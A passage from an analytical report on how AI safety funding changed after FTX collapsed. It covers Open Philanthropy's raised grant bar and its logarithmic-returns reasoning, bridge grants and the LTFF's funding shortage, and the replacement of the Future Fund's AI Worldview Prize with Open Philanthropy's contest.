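Karnofsky thought the difference between spending over 20 years and over 50 was "not huge," though the shorter period allows 46% more spending each year. The share assumed for longtermist work mattered more. Such work had received about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022, and the team assumed that it would eventually receive 30–50% of all the money available. Its yearly budget would be 67% larger at 50% than at 30%.

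The formula also shows why a fall in the stock market affects grantees. The share of capital a funder can spend depends only on the horizon and return, so a funder that loses half its capital has to halve its spending to make the rest last as long.

Open Philanthropy's new policy left room for its longtermist spending to roughly double before reaching a rate that would use up its longtermist capital in 20 years. That implies it was spending about 4% of that capital a year, less than the 5% return it assumed. Karnofsky expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the money for a few years, so he did not want a bar so low that he would soon have to raise it again.

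### Why losing one funder makes the next dollar more valuable

In his March 2024 review, Berger explained the higher bar with a model of diminishing returns. Let *F* be the total funding a field can expect from all sources, and suppose the good it does is *k*·ln(*F*), where *k* is a constant that depends on the field. The value of one more dollar is the derivative, *k*/*F*. If *F* falls by half, the next dollar is worth 2*k*/*F*, twice as much. A 1% cut in funding makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable.

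The value of Open Philanthropy's next dollar depended on the field's total funding, so that value rose when FTX's money disappeared, even though Open Philanthropy itself had lost nothing to FTX. Open Philanthropy expected the value to more than double because its forecast of the field's funding had fallen by more than half.

The same reasoning supports moving money into the field from other causes. Will Aldred, commenting on Karnofsky's November post, suggested shifting some of the global health budget to longtermist work. Jonathan Paulson asked in reply whether Open Philanthropy had moved money the other way when FTX arrived. If it had not, shifting money only toward longtermist work would be hard to justify. Open Philanthropy reconsidered the split over the following year, and Berger wrote that the collapse strengthened the case for spending on catastrophic risks.

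### How well the logarithmic assumption holds

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt makes a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns, starting with a field that has many separate problems. Some are thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are no more useful on average than the easy ones. Suppose ten problems cost about $10,000 each, ten cost $100,000 and ten cost $1 million. Solving the first group costs $100,000, the second $1 million and the third $10 million, but each group does about the same amount of good. Returns are therefore logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit.

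Cotton-Barratt also tested what happens when researchers don't know which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In a model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, close to the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns. He doubted that the gap mattered much in practice, because research usually opens up new questions instead of using up a fixed list.

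Evidence from science funding also suggests that halving funding somewhat less than doubles the value of the next dollar. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* studied successful researchers at a leading US institution and found that a 1% increase in a researcher's funding was associated with about 0.33% more publications, but 0.11% lower quality. If output is proportional to *F*^0.33, where *F* is funding, the value of the next dollar is proportional to *F*^−0.67, so halving funding multiplies that value by 2^0.67, or about 1.6. Subtracting the loss of quality lowers the output exponent to 0.22 and raises the factor to about 1.7.

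| Basis for the estimate | Increase in the next dollar's value when funding halves |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 2.0 times |
| Cotton-Barratt's model with 200 problems | 1.9 times |
| Cotton-Barratt's model with 100 problems | 1.4 times |
| Publications per researcher | 1.6 times |
| Publications adjusted for quality | 1.7 times |

The publication figures are a loose test because they measure how established scientists respond to bigger budgets, while a field can also use extra money to support more people. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites broader evidence, including drug approvals and the history of research, that fits a logarithm reasonably well.

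But Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning of a field, and AI safety in 2022 was still small and young. Halving the field's budget could also more than double the value of the next dollar if value drops steeply from the best projects to the worst. Berger believed that some grants to reduce catastrophic risks were far above the bar and others far below it.

The January percentages allow a rough check. If Open Philanthropy's past grants were spread evenly through a ranking of the whole field's grants, and returns are logarithmic, keeping the best 55% of the money makes the last dollar about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as valuable. Using 70% and 40% instead gives a range of 1.4 to 2.5. This may answer Todd's question, but it is not independent evidence for the model because it assumes logarithmic returns.

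*F* may be the weakest part of Berger's argument, since it depended on the mistaken forecast of the Future Fund's giving. If Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar because it expected money that was never likely to arrive, part of the 2022 increase corrected that error.

### Should a lasting funder have spent more?

Jakob, who had wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more and insure stranded projects, also argued that a funder that can predict its bar will fall later should lower it now. Otherwise it would turn down projects today that are better than the ones it will fund in a few years. Another commenter, Denkenberger, thought effective altruism might keep attracting billionaires, in which case funders could justify matching or even exceeding the 2022 rate of spending.

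This argument depends on whether the shortage was temporary. If a new donor was likely to arrive in 2025, it would have been sensible to spend some capital to keep good teams together until then. If not, that spending would have left Open Philanthropy with less money for a field that was still growing, and it would have had to raise its bar further. After the FTX collapse, it had good reason not to rely on a future billionaire donor.

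Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked Karnofsky why Open Philanthropy was planning for 20 to 50 years when many people expected very powerful AI much sooner. He suggested spending at least the AI money faster, over 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, that would mean spending 13–23% of the initial capital each year.

Just before FTX failed, Cook and Corlouer (2022) had reached a similar view in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded from their model that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even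 if AGI came early.

Karnofsky answered Cirstea in March 2023. He wanted to keep money for a "crunch time" shortly before powerful AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to do. He thought even a 10–25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason not to spend everything quickly. He had also looked at the ranked list and did not think the grants below the new bar were good enough to justify faster spending. Tristan Cook, who helped create the first model, agreed that the possibility of a crunch time was a reason to hold money back.

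Keeping a reserve makes sense, but it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy should spend less than the return on its capital, as the policy implied at first. Both models allow spending of about 5% a year, and Open Philanthropy seems to have started at about 4%. Cook and Corlouer found that in most cases the best schedule did only 5–15% better than spending just the returns, so a somewhat slow start probably did little harm if spending rose within a few years. The bigger risk was that promising teams would break up in the meantime, which neither figure captures well.

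### Could the ranking save projects that FTX had vetted?

A ranking of past grants gave no special weight to projects that had just lost their funding, which was a problem for people who wanted to save the Future Fund's best work. One commenter, Zachary Rudolph, urged Open Philanthropy to quickly assess organizations that had received most of their money from FTX and give emergency grants to the best. Rudolph argued that their staff would soon look for other jobs and be hard to get back. If an organization closed, anyone who later tried the same idea would have to explain why the first attempt had failed. Rudolph compared such grants to the wage subsidies that some countries used during the pandemic to keep workers attached to their employers.

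A ranking can account for some of this, because a track record and trained staff can move a project up the list, though perhaps not above the bar.

Including FTX's grants in the ranking made the new bar more realistic, because staff could see some of the projects their own grantees now had to compete with. But Karnofsky published percentages only for Open Philanthropy's grants, because he thought they would be easier to interpret. The share of the Future Fund's projects that would have passed is not public.

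### Should Open Philanthropy have published the tiers?

Applicants knew the bar had risen but not how high. Karnofsky said he could not give much detail because staff defined it by comparison with particular grants. "At least as good as the weakest tier 4 grant" means almost nothing to someone who doesn't know that grant.

The commenter weeatquince, who worked on starting new charities, wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the full list. Founders in longtermist work had to guess how cost-effective a charity needed to be, which made some of them hesitate to start, while founders in global health could look it up. Weeatquince argued that public rankings would also let other donors spot gaps. Weeatquince had previously used the LTFF's published grants to criticize it for neglecting policy work, and some other funders had then started looking into the area.

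Aleks_K, another reader, replied that people would treat a tier as a verdict on the whole organization, even though staff had judged only one grant. Many of the reasons for a ranking were also private, so outsiders could misread the list. Another commenter, Jason, noted that staff had ranked the grants quickly and for one purpose, and suggested treating each tier as accurate to within one tier either way. If so, publishing the line between tier 4 and tier 5 would have made the rankings look much more precise than they were.

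Several leaders volunteered to reveal their organizations' tiers, including Peter Wildeford for Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka for Lightcone. Jonas Vollmer offered to do the same for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented students, but withdrew the offer a few days later because he thought readers would misinterpret the results.

Telling each grantee its tier privately would have avoided most of these problems. An organization in tier 5 could have started looking for other donors in January instead of waiting for its grant to end. But Wildeford believed that grantees did not learn their tiers. Belfield pointed out that contacting 100 to 120 grantees would take senior staff a lot of time, especially if some disputed their ranking, and staff time was already scarce. A short message to the grantees below tier 4 would have taken less time and reached those who most needed to plan.

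### How much of the increase was due to FTX

The model of logarithmic returns gives a rough way to separate FTX's effect from that of the stock market. Suppose Open Philanthropy could give the field 100 units of money at the end of 2021 and 50 a year later. For FTX's collapse to cut the expected total in half at that point, FTX must have been expected to give another 50. This ignores smaller funders:

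| Event | Expected total | Increase in the next dollar's value |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 150 | |
| Open Philanthropy's assets fall by half | 100 | 1.5 times |
| FTX collapses | 50 | 2 times |
| Both together | 50 | 3 times |

FTX appears to be the larger cause here only because it failed after the fall in assets. If it had failed first, its collapse would have multiplied the value by 1.5, and the fall in assets would then have multiplied it by 2. Averaging over the two orders attributes half of the increase to each cause. Since Berger said the forecast fell by more than half, FTX accounts for at least half of the increase in this model. If FTX had been expected to give 100 units instead of 50, its share would be about 65%.

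Berger estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. A year of such growth could raise the value of the next dollar by another factor of 1.5, which would reduce FTX's share to about 37–50%. But Open Philanthropy had expected some of this growth, and a funder that plans ahead should already have allowed for that part when setting the old bar.

Global health is a partial comparison, because FTX gave little there. Berger and Oehlsen reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had raised its global health bar from 1,100–1,200 to slightly over 2,000, where 1 is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They attributed the increase to lower assets, more money going to catastrophic risks, and new health programs that offered better value, and did not mention FTX.

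A funding bar could rise a long way without a donor collapsing, and Karnofsky said in November that market losses alone were a reason to raise the longtermist bar. But comparing it with the global health bar does not isolate the effect of FTX's collapse. The global health bar rose partly because money shifted toward catastrophic risks, and FTX's failure had strengthened the case for that shift.

FTX's collapse was clearly responsible for the timing. Open Philanthropy's assets had already fallen by 40% in July without a pause in longtermist grants, and the pause came within days of the collapse. Its decisions after the market recovered are also evidence of FTX's effect. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had regained half of what it had lost, yet it decided to keep the higher bar while aiming to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks. In the example above, its money would have recovered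 from 50 units to 75, and the next dollar would have been worth twice as much as at the end of 2021, compared with only 1.2 times as much if FTX's 50 units had still been there.

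## Smaller funders, crowdfunding and mutual aid

Some grantees could not wait the six weeks Open Philanthropy allowed itself for borderline cases. Smaller groups offered bridge grants, job leads and emotional support within days of the bankruptcy, but they had little money. Their only publicly counted emergency grants totaled at most about $100,000 by early December. Two larger funds that relied on donations might have done more, but one was slow to pay grantees that winter and both were short of money by the following summer.

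### Nonlinear's bridge grants

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that helped start effective altruism projects, opened an emergency fund on November 13, three days before Open Philanthropy's call for applications. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) invited Future Fund grantees to apply if less than $10,000 would help them substantially. The form took under 10 minutes to fill out. Nonlinear took the idea from Fast Grants, which quickly funded research on Covid-19.

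A $10,000 bridge grant would last an independent researcher around five weeks at the rate of David Xu's Future Fund award, about $8,300 a month. That could cover most of the wait for an answer from Open Philanthropy, but not much work after a rejection.

On December 4, Minh Nguyen, an intern who helped plan the fund, gave the only public figures on it. Nonlinear had received about 40 applications and approved about 10 of the most urgent. Around eight applicants needed an answer within a week, one of them in less than three days. Nguyen wrote that staff looked for people in immediate financial trouble and for projects that would stop without bridge money. As far as Nguyen knew, the emergency grants had no conditions.

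Nonlinear does not appear to have published the total it granted. Ten grants at the limit would have cost just under $100,000, and funding all 40 applicants would have cost less than $400,000. Some of the money probably went to causes other than AI safety. Nonlinear later closed the fund and sent people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

The money came from Nonlinear's operating budget, and several other donors offered to help. None of it came from FTX, but the collapse affected Nonlinear too. The Future Fund had awarded it $250,000, which Nguyen counted as lost, and the fall in cryptocurrency prices had hurt Emerson Spartz, who gave Nonlinear a six-figure sum each year.

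One reader asked whether bridge money might end up with FTX's creditors. If a group had received $100 from FTX, spent half and frozen the rest, and Nonlinear then gave it $10, could the estate take $60 instead of $50? Another reader answered that the group's bank balance would not change the size of the claim, but could affect whether the estate pursued it and how much it recovered. A third pointed out that clawbacks would take months or years, and that a group that could hold the money that long did not need emergency funding. This last point holds for grants that cover rent and wages, because the grantee spends them quickly.

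Much of the discussion under the announcement was about Nonlinear itself. An anonymous commenter alleged that its leaders had mistreated employees and interns. The commenter acknowledged that this was gossip without hard evidence and thought people could still consider applying. Kat Woods denied the allegations and offered to share bank records. Two current interns and a former colleague of hers described good experiences.

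The dispute grew the following year. After interviewing 10 to 15 people, Pace (2023) concluded in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* that two former employees had had "quite horrendous experiences" there, though he warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. Woods (2023), in *Nonlinear’s Evidence*, argued at length that his claims were false or misleading. The two employees had left by July 2022, so their complaints predated the emergency fund. But the doubts about Nonlinear mattered in November 2022 because it was one of the few places where a donor with less than $250,000 could send money for grantees who had lost FTX funding.

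### Crowdfunding, jobs and peer support

On November 15, an EA Forum user asked in *Crowdfunding to Rescue FTX Grants* (2022) whether the movement should raise money from the public, as charities do after a natural disaster. The user admitted to knowing nothing about the math or the legal issues. The recorded answer linked to the call for applications that Open Philanthropy published the next day, and no campaign seems to have followed.

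A public appeal would first have needed somebody to decide which of the Future Fund's projects deserved the money, and the people best able to judge were already busy with Open Philanthropy's applications. After an earthquake, by contrast, donors can give to an established charity that already knows how to deliver aid.

Starting November 21, High Impact Professionals' *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (2022) offered help finding work. Grantees filled in a form about their background and availability. Depending on what they agreed to, the group would send them suitable openings, pass their details to employers or list them in a public directory.

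The video channel Rational Animations posted under the announcement that it might hire contractors such as scriptwriters, fact-checkers and illustrators. It had funding until at least about March, but it warned that it might be slow to decide and that anyone who needed work quickly should not wait for it.

In April 2023, High Impact Professionals said it did not know how many people had found work through the list. It had shared the list with many organizations but had not heard back, and it had prioritized new features over a costly survey.

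The EA Forum's list of resources also includes a post on community support from November 10, the day the Future Fund's team resigned, and a peer support network from November 14. These cost donors little and could help people regardless of how funders valued their work. Another entry is a round of AI safety microgrants, which had only $6,000 to give, in grants of up to $2,000.

Other grantees shared lists of funders that were still taking applications. One suggestion was a Future of Life Institute fellowship for PhD students working on AI safety, which covered tuition and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada. Its deadline was November 15, four days after the bankruptcy. Another was a $20 million program at the National Science Foundation, the US government's science funder, with a first deadline in May 2023. Both offered far more money than the emergency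 funds, but they were meant for doctoral students and established research groups. Neither would pay out in time to cover December's expenses.

SFF could move faster through its "speculation" grants, which it makes ahead of its regular rounds. Tallinn doubled the budgets for these grants, and SFF encouraged FTX grantees to apply. SFF does not appear to have published how much of this money went to those grantees. Private donors may have paid for other bridge grants that nobody announced.

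### What a small donor should do

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to connect donors with charities stranded by FTX's collapse. In *Open Thread 250* (Alexander, 2022), he wrote that FTX had asked charities what they could do with two or ten times as much money and encouraged them to do it. He thought the past year had been a terrible time to be a charitable funder, because FTX had funded every good opportunity so quickly, but that now was a great time. Many good charities needed only a little money to get through.

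He expected his effort to cover at most a few percent of the shortfall. Three percent of the estimated $90 million in unpaid grants across all causes would be $2.7 million, and 3% of the AI safety portion would be $300,000 to $630,000. How much his readers gave is unknown.

Alexander sent donors who could give more than $250,000 to Open Philanthropy, which the former Future Fund team was advising, and smaller donors to Nonlinear. He said he did not know Nonlinear well and pointed readers to the concerns about it. He also warned that both groups might rescue projects they would normally consider marginal, because they were trying to protect the movement's reputation as a safe place to do charity work. Donors who did not care about that reputation might prefer to choose projects themselves.

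The warning fits Nonlinear better than Open Philanthropy, which was largely keeping to its usual standard.

On December 1 a forum user asked how people with hundreds to millions of dollars should act on Alexander's argument. The user suggested that donors might want to help people who had quit their jobs because they expected a grant, as a kind of mutual insurance. The user did not think donors should save everything, because some projects existed only because FTX had so much money and would close in a year or two anyway.

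The simplest option for donors who were rich enough was to support Open Philanthropy's process. That spared them the work of judging applications, though their gifts would mostly have freed up Open Philanthropy's money for other things. SoGive, a group that advises donors, offered to help funders run their own grant rounds or to include their money in its next round, which was unlikely to happen before the summer.

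Another response was a new online platform where anyone could post a proposal. During prize contests, investors could fund a project early in the hope of sharing a later prize. The platform might have helped donors find projects that a large funder had overlooked. It was less suited to an emergency, because grantees had to attract attention on an unfamiliar site and investors had to believe that somebody would eventually pay for the results.

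A commenter with a legal background raised the clawback problem again, warning that a large gift might make an organization a more attractive target for FTX's estate and that some organizations would have to close even if they received one. In the commenter's view, a group with serious exposure might do better to settle with the estate, or go through bankruptcy itself, before accepting new money. The commenter saw no such risk for grantees whom the Future Fund had promised money but never paid, because they had nothing to give back.

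Small donations probably did the most good when they went to those unpaid grantees. Suppose a donor with $5,000 knew a student who had lost a summer stipend. The donor could judge the student's work from experience, pay at once and be fairly confident that the money would not end up with FTX's creditors. Giving the $5,000 to a large funder would have wasted that knowledge, even if the funder had accepted gifts that small. Donors who knew no grantees had less reason to bypass professional grantmakers.

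### Why the Infrastructure Fund slowed its payments

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund looked like a natural source of help. It supported local groups, podcasts and other projects that served the movement. It also funded some work closer to AI safety, including $50,000 for computing infrastructure for AI safety researchers.

On December 6, however, a forum user reported hearing that the fund had paused both new grants and payments on grants it had already approved. High Impact Engineers, a group for engineers in the movement, gave the clearest account:

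- The fund approved its grant in September.
- In mid-November it received a message that Effective Ventures, the fund's legal home, had paused grantmaking and payments.
- About two weeks later it heard that its grant would go ahead, and it signed an agreement.
- In early December it learned that the finance team still had not sent the money.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds (which includes the Infrastructure Fund), replied that it was still paying grantees and deciding on applications, but more slowly than usual, especially for large grants. He asked anyone who needed a decision within two weeks to email him, and pointed people affected by FTX to Open Philanthropy. The two accounts are consistent if grantmaking stopped completely in November and had slowly restarted by December.

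Effective Ventures does not seem to have explained the pause publicly at the time, but its exposure to FTX is the most likely reason. Its British and American charities housed several of the movement's organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre lost nearly $14 million that the Future Fund had promised it, and the FTX estate might demand back money that Effective Ventures had already received. Effective Ventures later agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That was about three-quarters of the $35 million that EA Funds paid out across all its funds in 2022.

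Giving What We Can, another organization housed there, said both charities were solvent and would remain so without the FTX money. A solvent charity can still have good reason to hold back cash when it doesn't know how large a claim it faces.

The commenter who warned about clawbacks said that, in the worst case, the estate's claim might exceed what Effective Ventures could freely spend, and a court might let creditors reach donations intended for EA Funds if the charities had not legally separated them. Some Catholic dioceses had made that mistake before going bankrupt. The commenter acknowledged having no inside information but thought donors could easily avoid even a small risk by giving elsewhere for a while.

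EA Funds could not easily have sent the money without Effective Ventures, whose operations team handled its payments and legal work. EA Funds had one full-time employee in 2023, and Linch (2023) reported that 60–80% of its operating budget historically went to that team. Leaving Effective Ventures would probably have meant building its own payments team. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the main funder of independent AI safety researchers, also depended on Effective Ventures' operations team.

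### The LTFF's shortage in 2023

One reader of the December discussion asked whether the LTFF could take over the Future Fund's most promising projects, so that small donors would not have to guess what others were funding. By the following August, the LTFF was itself appealing for donations.

In the appeal, published on August 29, 2023, Linch and Parikh wrote that the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund had an "unexpectedly large funding shortage." They set out what each needed for the next six months:

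| | LTFF | Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending | $6.2M | $5.0M |
| Donations expected anyway | $0.7M | $0.4M |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those | $1.4M | $0.8M |
| Remaining shortfall | $4.1M | $3.8M |
| Extra donations requested | $2.0M | $1.3M |
| Open Philanthropy's match on the extra donations | $2.1M | $2.5M |

The LTFF wanted to grant $1 million a month, the same pace as in 2022, when it paid out $12 million. Without the extra donations and their match, it would have had about a third of the money it planned to spend.

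Linch and Parikh thought much of the fall in donations was probably due to the FTX crash and to the funding gaps it left at other longtermist organizations, which were now asking the same donors for money. They guessed that low prices for technology stocks and cryptocurrency also explained part of it.

Demand had also grown for reasons unrelated to FTX. Many participants in SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had applied for money to continue their projects. Oliver Habryka thought these applications were better than usual and especially urgent. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager at the LTFF, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects in one batch, far more than the fund could afford.

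By then, the LTFF had raised its funding bar twice. It first did so in late 2022, after a review of how much money the whole field had, and then again because of worries about its own cash. It was granting more each month than it received, and had already promised some of the roughly $1.8 million it had in the bank to grantees.

Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's in 2022, added to the uncertainty by replacing its fixed grants with a temporary match. It would give each fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds hoped to become more independent, and Open Philanthropy wanted more distance to limit the risk to its reputation.

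In the short run, the match could make the LTFF more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If the appeal had gone exactly to plan, Open Philanthropy would have supplied $3.5 million of the $6.2 million, or 56%. Its share of the Infrastructure Fund's money would have fallen from 84% to about 66%. The match mainly changed who bore the risk, since a drop in small donations now cost each fund three times as much.

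By September 13 the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to grant about $550,000 a month, a little over half of its target. Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the period, but thought it could still use more well. According to EA Funds, donors had filled the match by December 21, so they had given at least $1.75 million. With the match, the LTFF had raised at least $5.25 million in under four months, about 85% of what it wanted to spend.

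Small donors were therefore willing to replace a good part of the missing money, at least when someone tripled their gifts. But their gifts came a year after the collapse and were as much for new applicants as for people who had lost FTX funding. EA Funds has since decided to close the LTFF and has opened a Transformative AI Fund with a similar purpose.

### New channels in the summer of 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka ran, opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 with about $5 million, mainly from Tallinn. The program aimed to give applicants quicker answers. In July Manifund, a funding website that grew out of the prediction market Manifold, started a regranting program with about $2 million. The LTFF had earlier given Manifold $200,000 to build its forecasting platform.

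Both programs opened more than six months after the bankruptcy and funded new projects, so neither was an emergency fund for stranded grantees. Manifund's program is directly connected to the Future Fund because it borrowed the regranting method. Lightspeed's connection is looser. It added a funder when applicants had few others, but slow decisions had been a problem before FTX failed.

Compared with the estimated $10 million to $21 million in unpaid AI safety grants, the sums look like this:

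| Source | Amount | Aimed at FTX grantees? | Size relative to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, about 10 grants | At most $100,000 | Yes | 0.5–1% |
| AI safety microgrants | $6,000 | No | Under 0.1% |
| SFF speculation grants | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Manifund regranting | About $2M | No | 10–20% |
| Lightspeed Grants | About $5M | No | 24–50% |
| LTFF appeal, with match | At least $5.25M | No | 25–53% |

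Adding up the last three rows would overstate how much money filled the gap, because part of the LTFF's total replaced grants that Open Philanthropy would previously have made, and many of the recipients had never applied to the Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy and Nonlinear both aimed to help FTX grantees. Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants alone totaled more than seven times the maximum Nonlinear could have paid for its first 10 approvals.

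Small funders could have helped more than their dollar totals suggest, because the people in the most urgent trouble needed so little money. As of June 2022, the Future Fund's 119 awards below $50,000 came to only about $2 million across all causes. Lightspeed's $5 million could have replaced them all twice over, but it did not open until June 2023, four months after Korbinian Kettnaker left Cambridge.

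## The cancelled AI worldview prize and the contest that replaced it

In September 2022, the Future Fund also launched an essay contest with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about how soon advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. The fund closed six weeks before the deadline and does not appear to have paid any prizes. Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest on nearly the same questions and awarded six entries a total of $225,000.

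### What the Future Fund offered

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that they were running the contest because the fund's AI grants depended on difficult judgments that they thought outsiders had not examined closely enough. They also wanted to test whether large prizes were a good way to spend a lot of money. Entrants had from September 23 to December 23 to submit their work.

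The questions were about AGI, which the fund pictured as a world in which a computer program could do any job a person can do for $25 an hour or less, though AI that changed the world as much in some other way would also count. An entry could win by moving the fund's estimate to one of these levels:

| Question | Fund's estimate | Level for $500,000 | Level for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will humanity lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of its potential? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
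| Will AGI arrive by January 1, 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 1, 2100? | 60% | 30% | None |

The estimates were Beckstead's own, and he said he would be willing to bet either way at those odds. He thought the yearly chance of AGI arriving was about twice as high then as it would be at the end of the century. If that chance falls in a straight line and adds up to 60% by 2100, it starts at about 1% and ends at about 0.5%. The first 20 years add up to about 20%, which matches his estimate for 2043. For the risk of catastrophe, he relied mostly on an analysis by Joe Carlsmith. He noted that he cited Open Philanthropy's research heavily, so the two funders shared many of the assumptions that the prize was meant to test.

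In odds, a 15% chance is 15 to 85 and a 35% chance is 35 to 65, about three times as high. To win a $500,000 prize, an essay had to raise or lower Beckstead's odds by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.5. For $1.5 million, the factor was between 6 and 17.

The fund also offered smaller prizes for people who could not do that. It would pay $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on one of the questions, and the same for the standard critique of its position. It also promised at least six other prizes, three of $50,000 and three or more of $15,000, though it might award fewer if somebody won a larger one. It had therefore promised to pay at least about $195,000, while one top prize on each question would have cost $3.5 million.

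Fund staff would choose the winners, and they did not plan to read every entry. As a check, a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) would review some of the popular entries. If the panel thought staff had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000.

Readers criticized this design. One thought it strange to offer so much for changing one person's views rather than for arguments that would persuade many people. Another thought three months was too short for people with jobs, and suggested six months or a year. A third pointed out that an essay could convince the fund that it was working on the wrong part of the AI problem and still win none of the large prizes. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment and that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge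 fairly easily.

### What entrants lost

The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists 16 essays posted by November 10, when the Future Fund's team resigned. Other entrants were still writing. On November 13, Arel (2022) reported in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* having spent a couple of weeks on research and planning to spend another five. Beckstead, by then writing only on his own behalf, wrote in a note added to the prize announcement that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

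The prize money belongs with the grants that people only expected. The fund had not chosen any winners, so nobody lost an award. The rules also left every decision to the fund and barred entrants from holding FTX's charity liable for damages. Entrants lost the time they had spent and a chance at a prize, but they were better off than a student who had left a job for a promised grant.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

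Open Philanthropy announced plans for its own contest on November 21, while most of its new longtermist grants were on hold. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want the entrants' effort to go to waste. He called the contest "a new contest, not a continuation" and warned that the prizes would be smaller. In December he confirmed that anything published since September 23, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, could be entered.

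In March 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) gave the details and set a deadline of May 31. The contest kept two of the Future Fund's three questions, on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, and dropped the one about 2100.

| | Future Fund prize | Open Philanthropy contest |
|---|---|---|
| Main way to win | Move the fund's estimate by a set amount | Inform the judges' thinking |
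| Largest prize | $1.5M | $50,000 |
| Least it would pay | About $195,000 | $225,000 |
| Judges | Fund staff, with superforecasters as a check | Open Philanthropy employees and contractors |
| Entries read | Only some | All |
| Result | No known payments | 135 entries, six winners |

Judges scored each essay from 0 to 10 on how far it raised points that changed a judge's beliefs, weighted at 67%, and how well it clarified the ideas behind the question, weighted at 33%. An essay could do well without changing anyone's central estimate, for example by identifying what to research next. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, one or two judges would first check that each essay was a serious attempt. Other judges would then pick at least 24 finalists, and up to eight judges would choose the winners.

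Open Philanthropy would have had trouble copying the Future Fund's thresholds because its judges did not agree on a starting point. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two levels at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for moving Beckstead's estimate. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe varied even more, from 5% to 50%.

Fixed prizes were also fairer to entrants, who knew that somebody would win and how much. But the Future Fund's design had one advantage, which was that it could not pay a large prize without admitting that its estimate had changed and by roughly how much. Open Philanthropy could pay all six prizes without any judge reporting a new estimate, and it seems to have done so. When it announced the results, a reader asked how its views had changed. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy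 AI Worldviews Contest*, replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton." Another reader asked which essays had changed anyone's mind and how, but nobody answered in the thread.

### Two winning essays

The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to an essay about interest rates and one about human evolution.

In *AGI and the EMH* (the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that financial markets did not expect advanced AI soon. If people expect to be much richer in a few years, they have less reason to save now. The same is true if they expect to be dead. Either way there is less money to lend, so interest rates should rise. The essay uses a standard formula from economics:

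*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future (including for the chance that they die), *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. At the end of 2022, the rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% after inflation.

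Investors are uncertain about AI, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which AGI might arrive in any year. They took the 15% risk of catastrophe from the Future Fund, and tested the fund's estimate and thresholds for 2043:

| Chance of AGI by 2043 | Predicted rise in the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (lower threshold) | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% (Beckstead's estimate) | 1.1 points |
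| 45% (upper threshold) | About 3 points |

A 50% chance of AGI within five years would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points, and it had not risen by anything close to that. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AGI was further away than many people in the field believed, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who recognized the mistake could make a fortune by betting against government bonds.

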